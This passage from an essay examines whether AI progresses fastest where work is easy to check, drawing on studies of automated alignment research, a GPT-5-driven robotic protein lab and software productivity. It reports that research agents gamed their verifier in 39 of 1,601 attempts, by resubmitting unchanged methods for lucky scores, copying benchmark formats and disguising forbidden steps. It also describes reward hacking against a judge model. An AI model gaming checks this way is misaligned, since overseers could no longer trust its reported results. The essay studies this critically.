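Human judgment is also a noisy standard. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. This is why Kirgis and colleagues used graders who had spent months on the same question. But these graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly the same problems,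 so a software fault is a less likely explanation. Still, the study covers only two questions, and no human team had to answer them in six days.

### Research with benchmarks to improve

The same model did much better on research with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small language models, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. Public benchmarks already measured each behavior.

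Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short description of it, and used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed,

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

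and combined these values by their geometric mean. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by improving only the easiest benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods the team selected for further tests also worked on larger models and nearly always reduced the unwanted behaviour in simulated conversations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

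The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems these ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues also interpret the comparison as stronger evidence for the value of testing many attempts than for whose ideas were better.

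The agents also tried to exploit weaknesses in the verifier. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 for machine-learning research, but they are not a controlled experiment on checkability because their standards for success differed. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve on an untrained baseline, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write something worth publishing. The Anthropic agents also had shared notes and a system built for the task.

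Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so each test would be slow. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more serious concern that work on questions people find hard to judge could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, which would make a safety case built on that work convincing but wrong.

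### A loop with a laboratory in it

In biology, experiments can be slow even when their results are clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and describes an attempt to speed it up. GPT-5 designed experiments, and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. The goal was to lower the cost of making a standard test protein using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

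Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments in six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and the laboratory tested the rest on 384-well plates. The preprint gives a total of 29,527 different mixtures, but its figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and the yield was 27% higher.

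The planned incubation time was 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation in total, yet a round took about a month on average. Most of the time must have gone into other things, such as preparation, waiting for machines and changing the set-up, so faster chemistry alone would hardly have shortened the project.

Other changes besides the loop contributed to the gain. Before the fourth round, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and a preprint containing the recipe it was supposed to beat. Cost and yield improved sharply in that round, and the study's own preprint attributes the improvement to all these changes together. The $698 figure comes from another team's paper, not a side-by-side test. A fair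 test would also need to compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation method using the same robots, ingredients and number of plates.

The measurements were also noisy. At first, repeats of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, until staff changed some of the stock solutions and cut the typical variation to 17%. Averaging four repeats halves this to about 8.5%, which can still hide a small improvement. Yields on the small plates also only imperfectly predicted yields in the larger tubes used for the final comparison. Two of the best mixtures each yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes, but on the plates one yielded 0.29 and the other 0.72 (with a lot of variation between repeats).

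### What one check takes

| Work | Time for one check | What it uses | Main source of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuning | At least a minute to compile, then a timing run | A graphics chip | Gaps in the correctness test | Lange and colleagues |
| Formal proof | Short enough to repeat after every edit | Computing time | A statement that differs from the intended problem | Moalla and colleagues; Gupta and Joshi |
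| Ordinary software | Automatic tests, then a wait for a reviewer | Reviewers' attention | Faults that tests and hurried reviewers miss | He and colleagues |
| Laboratory biology | 20 hours of incubation, about a month per round | About 3 cents of ingredients per reaction, plus robots and staff | Variation between repeats, small-scale tests | Smith and colleagues |
| Open-ended research | Days | Experts on the exact question | Disagreement between experts | Kirgis and colleagues |
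| Writing | Can be longer than the writing took | Fact-checkers and readers | Criteria that miss what matters | *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*; Gupta and Joshi |

The 3 cents follow from the published recipe's cost of $1,676 per litre and a reaction volume of 20 millionths of a litre.

The robotic laboratory tested an average of about 160 mixtures a day, but the results could inform GPT-5's next designs only five times before the last round. A kernel loop with a one-minute check could in principle run more than a thousand rounds in a day. In biology, robots therefore make it much easier to run many tests in each round than to run many rounds.

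### Making work easier to check

When a task lacks a good verifier, people can sometimes build a substitute. The most reliable is to translate a claim into a formal statement and check a proof of it, but most questions about essays, diets or products can't be stated formally, and even when they can, the translation can be wrong.

Simulators replace a slow experiment with a calculation. They work best when developers can compare them with reality, as Google did with its data centres. But a loop that searches for the highest simulated score will move towards conditions in which the simulator scores the candidate too highly. The small plates served a similar purpose in the protein project, and the team retested leading mixtures in tubes rather than rely on the plate results alone.

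For writing and research, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to judge the work. This makes a vague standard more explicit, but the list can be wrong even when the judge applies it correctly. For example, a paper that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 95%, even if it is worthless because the one it fails is whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. A judge can also reward style. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against a judge of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward once the researchers rephrased its answers.

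A predictor trained on past experiments can estimate a new experiment's result before anyone runs it. Chen and colleagues propose such a predictor for safety research in which each experiment takes days, but they haven't built one. It could be a useful filter even if it is often wrong. If 10 of 1,000 ideas are good, and the predictor passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, researchers run 108 experiments instead of 1,000 and lose one good idea. The predictor couldn't replace the experiments, because 99 of the 108 ideas it passes are bad. It is also likely to be least reliable on ideas unlike any in its training data, which may include the most valuable ones.

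### Other explanations for the pattern

AI seems to have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. This fits Wei's law, but ease of checking is not the only difference between these fields and others.

Benchmark selection could create part of the pattern. Few hard-to-score benchmarks become popular, as Wei notes, so fast progress on hard-to-check work could go unrecorded. Easy scoring can also make progress look more useful than it is. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and the gap between code and releases is another reason for caution. But selection can't explain everything, because the agents failed at open-ended research when Kirgis and colleagues did measure it, at great expense.

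Training data is a serious alternative explanation for AI's advantage in software. Demirer and colleagues cite the large supply of code and its regular structure as reasons for AI's early use there. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. This gap fits either explanation, because changes to old code may be harder to check, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which the models' training data may cover better.

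Progress in formal proof suggests that the amount of data alone doesn't explain why AI improves faster in some fields than in others. People had written few proofs in Lean compared with the amount of ordinary text, but AlphaProof still became strong by generating proofs and having Lean check them. A good verifier can make up for a shortage of human examples. Writing can't confirm this conclusion, because although there is plenty of text to learn from, we have no reliable way to measure good writing and so can't say whether AI has improved less at it.

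Investment is harder to rule out. Companies spend heavily on coding tools because customers pay for them and because the tools help build the next model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. Easy checking may attract some of this money, since it lets investors and managers see progress. If so, checkability has its effect partly by attracting investment, and comparing fields with equal budgets would miss that part.

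The best evidence that the verifier itself matters comes from experiments that change only the verifier. In the runs by Rad and colleagues, for example, the same model learned less from the same programming problems when the verifier accepted many wrong answers. Data and investment can't explain that difference. But the experiment varied the verifier's reliability within one easily tested field, so we can't infer from it how much of the gap between programming and, say, biology comes from checking. A more direct test would be to give the same agents the same research questions with and without a trusted score, and have experts grade the results without knowing which are which.
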